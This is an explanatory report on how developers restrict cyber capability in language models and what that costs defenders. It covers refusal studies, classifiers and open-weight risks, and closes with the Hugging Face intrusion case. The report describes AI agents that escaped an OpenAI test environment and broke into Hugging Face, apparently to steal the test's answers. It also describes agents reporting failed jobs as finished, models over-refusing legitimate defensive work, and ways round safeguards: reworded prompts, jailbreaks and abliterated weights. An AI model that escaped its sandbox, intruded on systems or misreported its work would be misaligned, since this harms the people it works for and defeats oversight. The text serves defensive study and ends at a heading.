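# Restricting Cyber Capability in Language Models: The Cost to Defenders and the Effect of Removing Training Data

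## Why is it hard to restrict attack skills in a model without restricting defence?

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, limit what those models will do in cybersecurity so that people who break into computers get less help. But people who protect computers ask for much the same help. Security knowledge is *dual-use*, meaning useful for both attack and defence, so a limit aimed at attackers usually restricts some defenders too. Anthropic, which makes Claude, describes all security capabilities as dual-use.

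Developers restrict models because the models have quickly become good at attacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, runs them on *cyber ranges*, which are simulated computer networks. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of a whole company network, and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reported that this Anthropic model was the first to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that the length of cyber task the best models could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The two newest models were well above that trend.

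AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in none. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) noted that the network had no human defence team. The result therefore shows what an unrestricted model could do for an attacker on a network that nobody is watching, but not what the public versions will do.

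*Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (OpenAI, 2025) had set out the dilemma a year earlier. In three months, the scores of OpenAI's models on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden string, had risen from 27% to 76%. The company wrote that defensive and offensive work "often rely on the same underlying knowledge and techniques", and that no system could guarantee to prevent all misuse without severely harming defensive uses. It concluded that it would have to layer several kinds of safeguard rather than rely on one, such as withholding knowledge or vetting users. OpenAI has a commercial reason to take this view because it sells to defenders, but the work defenders do supports it.

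### What defenders need to know

Much of that work consists of finding flaws in software and confirming that they are real. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) divides it into stages and illustrates them with a 2016 bug in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. Security analysis explains the bug. In this case, a function handles errors badly, so the program may write data outside the memory reserved for it. A proof of concept is a minimal input that demonstrates the bug, here by making PHP crash. An *exploit* is code or a procedure that uses the bug to gain unauthorised access or control. A public exploit for this bug lets its user run commands on somebody else's server.

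Defenders need both the analysis and the proof of concept. A maintainer with a long list of suspected bugs has to find out which ones an outsider can reach, and has to run the test again after patching. Researchers disagree about exploits. Saebo and colleagues hold that every safety-trained model should refuse to write one. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) point out that even a request to carry out an attack can have defensive value, since defenders test their own systems by attacking them. Penetration testers do this professionally, with the owner's permission.

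Rules are hardest to write for proofs of concept. Saebo and colleagues asked three security experts to grade proof-of-concept requests from 1 to 4 by how little work would remain between a correct answer and a real attack. A level-1 answer only triggers the bug, while a level-4 answer is already an attack or nearly one. To check the scale, the researchers gave two models finished proofs of concept and asked for exploits. One of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, succeeded on 26 of 27 level-4 tasks with the proof of concept and on 15 without it. At level 3 the gain was smaller, from 14 to 17 of 24. So the scale measures a real difference in how close proofs of concept are to attacks, but the experts often disagreed about which were closer. Pairs of ratings matched exactly only 52.5% of the time, and in nearly 18% of pairs the two experts put the same request on opposite sides of the line between safe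 and risky.

Other defensive jobs use attack knowledge just as directly. A malware analyst takes a malicious program apart to learn what it does and how to remove it, and a competent programmer could build something similar from the analyst's description. People who harden a system need to know the routes intruders use in order to close them. Incident responders, who deal with a break-in during or just after it, retrace the intruder's steps and try to predict the next one. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) observe in *Defensive Refusal Bias* that defenders doing such work routinely handle attackers' tools and ask about them in attackers' vocabulary.

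### The same question from a responder and a malware author

Some malware comes back every time an infected computer restarts, an ability security workers call persistence. On a Windows machine, the malware may have added itself to the list of programs that start at login, or set itself up as a background service or a scheduled task. A responder might ask a model to explain the mechanism, because deleting the malicious file is not enough if another entry fetches a new copy at the next restart. A malware author who has seen the technique in someone else's code might ask for the same explanation in order to use it. Campbell and colleagues use nearly the same example. Both people can ask "how does this persistence mechanism work?" in exactly those words, and a correct answer helps both.

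If the model asks what the answer is for, an attacker can lie and say they are responding to an incident. In an example from Linder and colleagues, two requests asked for a search of a company's cloud storage for files with names like "password", then for the files to be downloaded and the logs wiped. The requests differed only in their opening words, but three leading models refused one and complied with the other, so an attacker who is refused can rewrite the opening.

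Linder and colleagues propose judging requests by their technical content rather than their stated intent. Their framework rates how much of an attack the answer would perform, how much harm that attack could do, how much expertise the answer contains, how far it would help a defender and how often legitimate users make such a request. This separates some requests that look alike. For example, a user might ask how to make software start automatically on Windows or on a Cisco Meraki network device. MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques, lists both under the same heading. The framework rates the Windows request as low-risk, within the skills of someone with one to three years' experience, and quite common in honest use. It rates the Cisco request as riskier, expert-level and uncommon. A developer could reasonably allow the first and refuse the second.

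The framework cannot separate the responder from the malware author, though, because their requests have the same content. The developer has to choose one answer for both by considering everyone who is likely to ask. An attacker can also split a large job into small requests that each look harmless, a weakness that Linder and colleagues acknowledge.

If the developer's answer is no, the responder gets a *false refusal*, which is a refusal of a legitimate request. Campbell and colleagues also count deflections, such as advice to consult a professional, and answers too general to act on. The opposite error is harmful compliance, where the model helps the attacker. When defenders and attackers send the same request in the same words, a stricter rule reduces harmful compliance but produces more false refusals, and a looser rule does the reverse. Reducing both errors at once requires information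 that the request does not contain. Campbell and colleagues note that well-known safety benchmarks such as HarmBench measure only harmful compliance and count every refusal as a success. An earlier cybersecurity benchmark, CyberSecEval 2, did measure a false refusal rate, but on artificial challenges.

### Where a developer can restrict a model

A developer can restrict a model through its training data, the refusals it learns later, *classifiers* (separate models that score requests or answers for risk and can block them), and the choice of who gets access. How well each restriction lasts depends on who holds the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Users reach a *closed model* only through its developer's service or a licensed host. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an *open-weight model*.

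| Point of restriction | What it acts on | Who can undo it | Can the developer change it after release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | What the model knows | Closed: the developer. Open-weight: anyone able to train the model on the missing material | Only by more training; downloaded copies stay as they are |
| Learned refusals | How the model responds | Closed: the developer, and users who find a way round them. Open-weight: anyone able to retrain the model | By issuing a retrained version; downloaded copies stay as they are |
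| Classifiers | Requests and answers as they pass through the service | Closed: the developer, and users who evade detection. Open-weight: whoever runs the copy | Closed: at any time. Open-weight: no |
| Access | Who may use which version | Closed: the developer. Open-weight: the restriction ends on publication | Closed: at any time, including withdrawal. Open-weight: no |

The earliest of the four restrictions is on training data. A model begins with general pretraining on a very large body of text, may go through *mid-training* on selected data, and then enters *post-training*, which shapes how it behaves and performs tasks. *Data filtering* removes chosen material so that the model does not learn from it, as the Chinese developer Moonshot did with cyberattack material for Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) presents the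 choice of training data as a key way to make models safer, including after someone has tampered with them. Filtering is also the least selective of the four. A model that never learned how persistence works cannot explain it to a malware author or a responder, and no account setting can restore the knowledge. A user may be able to restore some of it by pasting the missing material into the prompt. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) raises that problem for unlearning, which tries to delete knowledge from a trained model, and it seems likely to apply to filtered data as well.

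Refusals learned in post-training leave the knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier work by Jain and colleagues, who found that later training tends to put a thin "wrapper" over a capability and rarely alters the capability itself. A *jailbreak*, a prompt built to get past a refusal, can therefore still draw out the answer. Developers have made jailbreaking harder. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but about one request in twelve still got past this layer. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts that the company rates as higher risk, so even a learned refusal can now vary somewhat with the user.

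Classifiers are easier to adjust because the developer can change them without changing the main model. The categories they enforce show the dual-use problem. On the Opus and Sonnet versions of Claude, Anthropic has blocked both "prohibited use", such as writing ransomware, which has little or no defensive application, and "high-risk dual use", such as exploiting vulnerabilities, which it says has legitimate defensive applications. For another model, Claude Fable 5, the second category includes penetration testing, according to IT Brief New Zealand. Anthropic therefore accepts some false refusals by design. OpenAI also expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, and warned that the checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate defensive work.

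Access control is the only one of these measures that can, in principle, be used to distinguish the responder from the malware author, because it relies on facts about the person. A developer can limit a model to a chosen group, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview under Project Glasswing. It can also offer *verified access*, in which users who prove their identity and purpose get a model with fewer cyber restrictions. Either way, the developer has to judge applicants correctly, and a defender without approval gets only the restricted model.

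A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to enforce classifiers and access control, monitor use, ban abusers or recall copies. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists the benefits for users, who can run the model privately without sending data to the developer, adapt it to their own tasks, and rely on a version that nobody can alter or withdraw. Defenders value these benefits too. The only safeguards that remain in the downloaded model are the effects of its training data and its learned refusals, and the refusals are weak protection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of AI risks, finds that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. When AISI tested the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, the model occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past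 the refusals by retrying a few times. A lasting safeguard on an open-weight model therefore needs *tamper resistance*, the ability to survive further training by someone who holds the weights.

Open-weight models also limit how long a closed model's restrictions can keep a skill from becoming widely available. In mid-2026, AISI found that leading open-weight models performed about as well on its cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months before them. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

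## How often do models refuse legitimate defensive work, and what sets off the refusal?

In the most detailed measurement so far, three language models from 2024 refused about one in eight requests from people defending computer networks. Anthropic's newer 2026 models, tested without their classifiers, helped with about 97% or more of the permitted security requests. The classifiers around the public versions also block some legitimate work, but the published figures mostly measure how far that blocking has fallen rather than how common it is.

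The triggers for refusal are less clear. The 2024 models refused more often when a request contained attackers' vocabulary or a claim of permission, but most of the requests they refused contained neither.

### One in eight requests at a student competition

*Defensive Refusal Bias*, a study by Campbell and colleagues at Scale AI, measured how often models refuse legitimate defensive work. Scale AI supplies AI developers with training data and evaluations. The study used 2,390 exchanges from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, a US contest in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Each exchange was one request and one answer from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B.

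The researchers counted 291 refusals, or 12.2% of requests. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. By task, the refusal rates were 43.8% for system hardening, 34.3% for malware analysis, 22.7% for vulnerability assessment and 18.9% for incident response. The models refused no requests about log analysis.

The differences in refusal rates between tasks are less reliable than they look. The paper doesn't report how many requests each task had, and a rate of 43.8% could come from as few as 7 refusals in 16 requests. The researchers also sorted requests by searching for keywords in a fixed order and using the first match. Log analysis came last, so a request about logs that also mentioned a breach, a password or a firewall went into another group. The 0% refusal rate for log analysis therefore partly reflects the sorting, which left that group with the least alarming requests.

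Campbell and colleagues treated every request as legitimate because everyone asking was taking part in an authorised competition. That is a fair assumption about the people, but not every request looked defensive. One person asked for a "sprayer", a program that tries default passwords on every web application on a network, for a competition try-out. Some caution is reasonable when a model has only the text of such a request.

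The study doesn't show how much the refusals hindered the teams. The researchers planned to compare each team's refusal rate with its competition score, but the paper reports no result.

### Counting refusals by stock phrases

The researchers searched the 2,390 answers for stock phrases such as "I can't help" and "against my guidelines" instead of reading them all, and counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any of the phrases. The list also included warnings such as "potentially malicious" and "could be used for", so a helpful answer about finding malware might be counted as a refusal because it told the user to look for potentially malicious files. Such errors would probably be most common in malware analysis and incident response, where the reported refusal rates are high.

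According to the paper, the 12.2% includes vague answers. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, a blog post about the study, instead describes the 12.2% as outright refusals and adds that counting vague answers raises the total. The published list of phrases fits the blog post's account better, since none of the phrases would catch an answer that was merely vague.

Three of the researchers checked the phrase search by labelling 200 answers themselves. The search agreed with their majority verdict 80% of the time. It flagged 50% of the answers as refusals, while the researchers flagged 35%. These figures imply that the search wrongly flagged 35 answers and missed 5 refusals.

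The refusal rates published by Campbell and colleagues are not necessarily upper bounds, although the paper concludes that they are. The search flagged half of the 200 answers in the check but only 12% of the full dataset, so the checked answers can't have been typical. If the same error rates held in the full dataset, about 100 of the 291 counted refusals would not be real refusals, and the search would have missed about 105 real ones among the other 2,099 answers, so the two errors would nearly cancel. That estimate is rough, because it rests on only five missed refusals, but it suggests that the overall rate of 12% could be about right even if a third of the counted refusals are wrong. Comparisons between kinds of request are less reliable, because the errors may not cancel within each kind.

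### Attack vocabulary and claims of permission

To learn which requests the models refused, Campbell and colleagues searched for 11 words that attackers use: exploit, payload, shell, bypass, crack, brute, dump, pivot, C2 (short for "command and control", the channel an intruder uses to direct infected machines), obfuscate and evasion. They also searched for signs of authorisation, such as "blue team", the usual name for defenders in an exercise.

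The paper gives rates for these groups but not their sizes, which follow from the overall total. If *x* requests contained an attack word, then 0.305*x* + 0.112(2,390 − *x*) must equal 291, so *x* is about 120. The same method gives the other approximate counts below.

| Requests | Approximate number | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| With an attack word | 120 | 30.5% |
| Without an attack word | 2,270 | 11.2% |
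| With a sign of authorisation | 130 to 140 | 21.8% |
| Without a sign of authorisation | 2,250 | 11.6% |
| With an attack word and a sign of authorisation | 10 | 50.0% |
| With an attack word only | 110 | 28.7% |

The 50% rate, the highest in the table, comes from only about ten requests, of which the models refused five, so it can't support much. The difference between requests with and without attack words is much too large to be chance, but its cause is uncertain. Campbell and colleagues call the two groups "semantically equivalent", but one group is just the requests that contained an attack word and the other is the rest, with no matching between them. People who write "payload" or "crack" may also be asking for riskier things. A better test would send the same request twice, once with the word and once with a neutral substitute. The paper's appendix describes rewriting requests this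 way, but the paper reports results only for removing signs of authorisation.

Only about 36 of the 291 refused requests contained an attack word, so roughly seven in eight refusals must have had some other trigger.

The result for authorisation is more surprising, since a defender would expect "I'm on the blue team" to help. Campbell and colleagues suggest that a justification may alert the model that the request is sensitive, or that the model may have learned that people trying to get round its refusals often claim to be security researchers. When they had the authorisation removed from the requests but kept the technical content, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, a drop of about 11 refusals.

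This is better evidence than the comparison of attack words, because the task stays the same. But the paper describes the rewritten requests as ones the models had refused, and a model that refuses a borderline request once may answer the same request the next time. To separate this from the effect of rewording, the researchers would have needed to resend the original requests too, and the paper describes no such control.

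The search for authorisation was also loose. It counted "our network", "competition" and "defender", which are weak evidence of permission. "Defender" would match Microsoft Defender, Windows' built-in antivirus program, which students protecting Windows machines might well ask about. The researchers excluded "PowerShell", an ordinary administration tool, from matches for "shell", but they list no similar exception for Defender.

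The safest reading is that claiming permission did not reliably help with these models and may have made refusals more likely. Framing can also make refusals less likely, as in the cloud-storage example from Linder and colleagues. Campbell's blog post reports that, in the competition data, the models also seemed somewhat more willing to help when a defender described damage already happening. Campbell gives no figure for this and says the benefit disappeared when attack words or claims of authorisation were present.

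### Predicting which requests a model will refuse

Campbell and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to predict refusals, each from different information about the request. One used an *embedding* of the request, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Another used only whether the request contained an attack word or a sign of authorisation.

They measured the predictions by *AUC*, the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen refused request than to a randomly chosen answered one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect sorting gives 1.

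| Information given to the classifier | AUC |
|---|---|
| Embedding and all the researchers' labels | 0.842 |
| Embedding only | 0.827 |
| All the researchers' labels | 0.669 |
| Which model answered | 0.623 |
| Attack words and authorisation | 0.572 |
| Type of task | 0.569 |

Refused requests also resembled one another in meaning. On average, the models refused 32.7% of the ten requests closest to a refused one, and 12.3% of the ten closest to an answered one.

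Campbell and colleagues infer that the models had learned to refuse requests whose meaning is close to harmful material, including many defensive ones, rather than requests that contain certain keywords. In their account, an attack word makes a refusal more likely because it moves the request's meaning closer to that material. This would explain why most refused requests contained none of the 11 words. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome* describes the same problem with restricting whole topics, since a ban on a subject blocks requests of high value to defenders.

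The test supports that account less strongly than the gap between 0.827 and 0.572 suggests. Only about one request in ten, and about one refused request in five, contained an attack word or a sign of authorisation. A classifier that used only those words could not sort the remaining requests, even if the words always raised the risk of refusal. On the counts above, it would score about 0.56, so the low score of 0.572 mostly reflects how rare the words were.

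An embedding, by contrast, carries information about every request, including its subject, its phrasing and the vocabulary that the researchers left off their list. It may also help predict mistakes in the refusal labels, since questions about malware are likely to produce answers containing "potentially malicious". So the content of a request, broadly understood, predicts whether the phrase search will count the answer as a refusal. The test does not show which part of the content matters, and Campbell and colleagues leave open what the boundary represents. But the result counts against the blog post's statement that vocabulary was the strongest signal in the data.

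### Agents that fail without refusing

The competition study covers people who type a question and read the answer. Campbell and colleagues were more worried about agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own. A person can reword a refused request, but an agent may fail and still report the job as finished. Developers tend to tell a security agent that it has authorisation, which might make refusals more likely if the competition result holds.

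David and Gervais (2026), in *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents*, tested agents on 30 small tasks they wrote around software with known defects. The agent had to find a flaw, check whether an outsider could reach it, show that it could be triggered, confirm that a patch worked, or write a report. Everything ran in a sandbox, an environment isolated from outside systems. Automatic checks decided whether each run had succeeded.

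The researchers compared four official open-weight models with versions that other people had altered to refuse less. Some of the altered versions were "abliterated", meaning that someone had edited the model's weights to weaken its refusals. If safety training hindered defensive work, the altered versions should do better at it. Each version made 150 attempts at the security tasks and 60 at ordinary coding tasks as a control.

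| Model | Security: official | Security: altered | Coding: official | Coding: altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.7% | 14.0% | 0.0% | 40.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.0% | 10.7% | 0.0% | 51.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 5.3% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3% | 0.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |

The altered versions of Google's two Gemma models did much better than the originals on security tasks, but David and Gervais's rule prevents them from attributing that gap to security restrictions. They had decided not to do so if the coding tasks showed a similar gap, which they did for both Gemma pairs. Refusals can't explain the 31B model's result, because it did not refuse once in 600 security runs. Its altered version also did far better on ordinary coding, where there was nothing dangerous to refuse.

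The official 31B model seems to have had trouble with the test setup. All 50 of its runs ended in tool failures when the software that passed commands between model and sandbox was strict, compared with one of 50 for the altered version. The researchers then made the software less strict, and the tool failures stopped. The official model still solved none of the tasks, while the altered version solved ten of 50. In one run, the official model read the right file and wrote a plausible report but named the wrong function. A defender who followed that report would have looked for the flaw in the wrong place, and a count of refusals would not have included the error.

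Telling the official 31B model that its task was local, authorised and defensive made no useful difference. It succeeded in none of 150 runs with that statement and in one of 150 without it. Three other wordings, tested on a subset of the tasks, produced no successes either. This does not contradict the competition study, because the model never refuses, so these runs can't show whether a claim of permission makes refusals more or less common.

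David and Gervais warn that the altered models are "not clean causal counterfactuals" for safety training. Editing a model to reduce refusals may also change other behavior. The altered Llama, for example, had tool failures in 124 of 150 security runs, compared with 35 for the official version, so its poor score is weak evidence about the value of refusals. Removing restrictions also carried risks. The altered Gemma 26B took at least one unsafe action in 5.3% of runs and the altered Llama in 3.3%, although the altered Gemma 31B and Qwen took none.

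The models were also weak by late-2026 standards. No version of Gemma demonstrated a flaw or verified a patch, two of the jobs defenders most need done. The success rates are therefore a poor guide to how a leading model would perform. The more useful lesson is that researchers who want to know how much a restriction impairs an agent need to measure finished work as well as refusals, and to include a control task that the restriction should not affect.

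### What current models refuse

For newer models, the clearest numbers come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The two are the same model, but Fable is the public version and has stricter safeguards. Anthropic gave its models 61 malicious requests and 61 permitted ones, such as network reconnaissance and testing websites for vulnerabilities. Each model worked as a coding agent and received every request ten times. Anthropic left out the additional safeguards that a deployed model may have, so the results mainly reflect refusals the models learned in training.

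| Model | Helped with permitted requests | Refused malicious requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.7% | 83.6% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 99.0% | 90.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 98.4% | 90.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 90.7% |

The models failed to help with between 0.3% and 3.1% of permitted requests. These rates are far below the 19.5% that Campbell and colleagues reported for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the comparison is rough because Anthropic chose its own prompts and the students wrote theirs during a live contest. There were only 61 permitted prompts, so two that failed every time would be enough to produce Sonnet 5's rate.

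In some of the figures, models that refused more malicious requests also refused more legitimate ones. Opus 5 helped most often with permitted work but refused the fewest malicious requests. In an earlier comparison, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. This trade-off is not fixed, however, since Mythos 5 refused malicious requests as often as Sonnet 5 and helped with more of the permitted ones.

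Classifiers also screen requests to the public model. On Fable 5.1, a *probe* reads the model's internal activity and flags conversations that seem related to cybersecurity. A second model then examines those conversations, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block the request. On most of Anthropic's services, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers blocked requests, so a defender may still get an answer. Anthropic says the classifiers intervened so consistently in its cyber capability tests that Fable 5.1 performed almost the same as Opus 4.8.

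Some of this blocking is deliberate. According to SecurityBrief UK, Anthropic's classifiers target prohibited and high-risk dual uses. As a "safety margin", they also block some low-risk dual-use and benign requests that don't look clearly safe. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. When it later redeployed Fable 5 with a new classifier, it acknowledged that harmless requests would trigger the classifier more often during routine coding and debugging.

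Anthropic has since loosened the restrictions in stages. With Opus 5, it began allowing users at every access level to look for vulnerabilities in source code, the human-readable form of a program. It continued to block the same search in compiled programs, because attackers lack the source code more often than defenders do. Fable 5.1 follows the same rule. Anthropic accepts that the rule blocks some innocent work, since defenders sometimes lack the source code too, for instance when assessing a commercial product.

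To measure mistaken blocks, Anthropic sampled cyber-related sessions from users of Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones. These sessions included work such as patching known flaws, responding to incidents and configuring defences, all of which Anthropic classes as benign. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of them than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5.

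The later figures are relative changes. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users of Fable 5.1 could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that Fable 5.2, released in November, had about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing.

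These percentages count all blocks, not just mistaken ones, and come without a starting rate, so a 60% fall could mean a drop from 10% of sessions to 4%, or from 1% to 0.4%. If Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's, as Anthropic says, and users sent both models a similar mix of requests, then the fall between the two models suggests that more than half of Fable 5.1's cybersecurity blocks added no safety.

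In its public summary, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones. That claim covers harmless requests in general, so a defender can't use it to estimate how often Astra will refuse security work. The refusal rate may also depend on the risk rating OpenAI gives the user's account.

The effect of claiming permission may also have changed. With the 2024 models, the worry was that such claims made refusals of honest defenders more likely. Anthropic has since found that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation that it cannot verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does, and treats this as a weakness. If newer models accept these claims more often, defenders benefit, but so do attackers who make the same claims. This is one reason developers have begun to offer verified access.

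## What happens when a model refuses in the middle of a real attack?

In the best-documented case, the defenders had to switch models but still finished quickly. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Its staff asked leading commercial models to help work out what the agents had done, but the models refused much of the work. The staff moved the job to an open-weight model on their own machines and, by their account, finished in hours work that usually takes days. Switching must have taken some time, but nobody has published how much.

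### Reading 17,000 actions

The agents came from an internal OpenAI test of how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. They escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to steal the test's answers. The responders did not know this. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an autonomous AI attacker but could not name the model behind it. OpenAI announced its role five days later.

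While stopping the intrusion, the responders retrieved records from an outside machine that the agents had used as a base, and matched them to records from Hugging Face's systems. The resulting log covered about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, more than four in ten of them on one Saturday. Forlini (2026) noted in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of the actions failed. The responders therefore had to search a log too long to reconstruct by hand for the minority that had worked.

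They wanted a timeline, a way to tell real damage from decoys, and *indicators of compromise*, which are traces of an intruder such as file names or network addresses. They also urgently needed a list of every credential the agents had touched, because a stolen password or access token keeps working until somebody revokes it.

### What the commercial models refused

To get this analysis from a commercial model, the responders had to send it large volumes of real attack commands, exploit code and traces of the channel that the agents used to control infected machines. According to Hugging Face, the providers' guardrails blocked these requests because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the blocked tasks as malware analysis and incident-response analysis. Older models also refused both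 kinds of task fairly often in the student competition.

Hugging Face's first disclosure did not name the models. Its later report, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (27 July 2026), identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and said they "refused a large part of that work" (quoted in Forlini). *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT company noze, adds that the guardrails treated taking an exploit apart the same way as launching one.

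The two accounts differ on how much the models refused. In July's first version, using commercial models "did not work". In the later one, the models refused a large part of the work, so they presumably did the rest. The first version also blamed "providers", in the plural, but Forlini and noze mention only Anthropic's models. Neither account gives the number of requests or the share refused.

Hugging Face inferred the reason for the refusals, since a customer can see that a request has failed but usually can't see what inside the service caused it. The inference is plausible because a raw attack log looks much more like an attack than an ordinary question does. Few requests in the student competition contained even one attacker's word, while at Hugging Face the material to be analyzed was attackers' commands.

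A partial refusal may also do more harm than its size suggests. If a model reads the harmless parts of a log but refuses the parts with working exploits, the resulting timeline leaves out the most important events. The responders at Hugging Face noticed the refusals, but a team that had automated the whole process might miss them.

The Fable model available in July was almost certainly Fable 5. Anthropic has since reduced how often Fable blocks cybersecurity work, so Fable might be less likely to block the same log today. Sending the log to the current models would test this.

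### What GLM-5.2 did instead

The responders turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai had released about a month earlier. Fortune (2026) cited reports that it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so Hugging Face may have lost little capability by switching. Hugging Face ran a *quantised* copy, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory.

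Much of the work was decoding. To hide the data they sent out, the agents had split it into pieces, compressed it and scrambled it with XOR, an operation that combines data with a key and can be reversed with the same key. According to noze, a plain search of the log for passwords found only 25% of the secrets. The responders found four times as many when they reproduced the key.

This is the clearest indication of the harm a refusal could have caused. A team that couldn't decode the data would have missed three-quarters of the secrets, and an intruder could have kept using any that still worked. But the figures compare two search methods, not two models. A skilled analyst could have written the decoder by hand, though more slowly, and a commercial model might have helped with a narrower request that left out the attack commands.

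According to the later report's summary, reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the responders deciphered most of the hidden data with open-weight models, mainly GLM-5.2. They concluded that the only customer content the agents had opened was five datasets, apparently connected with the test. noze reports that the agents had also gained the ability to change Hugging Face's source code, but that a review found no unauthorised changes.

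Running the model locally also let Hugging Face keep sensitive data in its own environment. The log referred to the company's credentials, and Hugging Face wrote that neither those credentials nor any attacker data left its environment. That can only be true of the work with GLM-5.2, because the company had already sent the earlier requests to outside providers, and its description implies that they contained attack commands. If the commercial models had cooperated, the company would have sent them much more of the log.

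### How long was the delay?

Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, states that the switch to GLM-5.2 delayed the response, but doesn't say by how long or cite a source. Hugging Face's comparison of hours with days doesn't show the length of the delay either, because it compares analysis by AI with the usual way of working, not GLM-5.2 with Claude. The hours also may or may not include the failed attempts and the time spent setting up the new model.

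The dates set a rough limit on the delay. The agents' last action came at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after the security team had cut their network access, so nobody could have had the complete log before then. By 16 July, Hugging Face was describing an analysis of more than 17,000 events. The failed attempts, the switch and the successful analysis therefore probably all fitted into about three days, and the delay was some part of that time.

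The dates also suggest that most of the refusals came after the agents had lost access. If so, the delay did not give the agents more time inside Hugging Face's systems, and the remaining danger was that somebody would use a stolen credential. Hugging Face had revoked the credentials it knew about by 16 July. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, writes that OpenAI called four days later about Hugging Face credentials it had found in its own investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. None of these accounts describes anyone misusing a credential in the meantime.

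A fault in Hugging Face's alerting probably did more harm than the refusals. Several of its security systems had detected signs of the intrusion, according to noze, but the company did not raise the priority of the alerts or connect them during the attack. The agents were active for four and a half days, including a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day.

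### An attacker with no restrictions

Guardrails hindered Hugging Face's own work, while the attacker was not bound by any usage policy. The company called this "the asymmetry problem". On 16 July, it suspected that the attacker was using either a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open-weight one.

Neither guess was right. OpenAI has since explained that the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that it never meant to release. The company had deliberately switched off its production classifiers for the test to measure the models' full ability, Antipov (2026) reported in *ИИ отказался расследовать инцидент. Фильтры безопасности начали мешать разбирать реальные атаки*, on a Russian security news site. An ordinary criminal could not have rented that model. The case therefore shows that restrictions hindered a defender, but it is poor evidence that they fail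 to hinder criminals. The better argument that restrictions hinder defenders more than criminals is that anyone can download GLM-5.2, as Hugging Face did.

### Refusals partway through the OpenCode response

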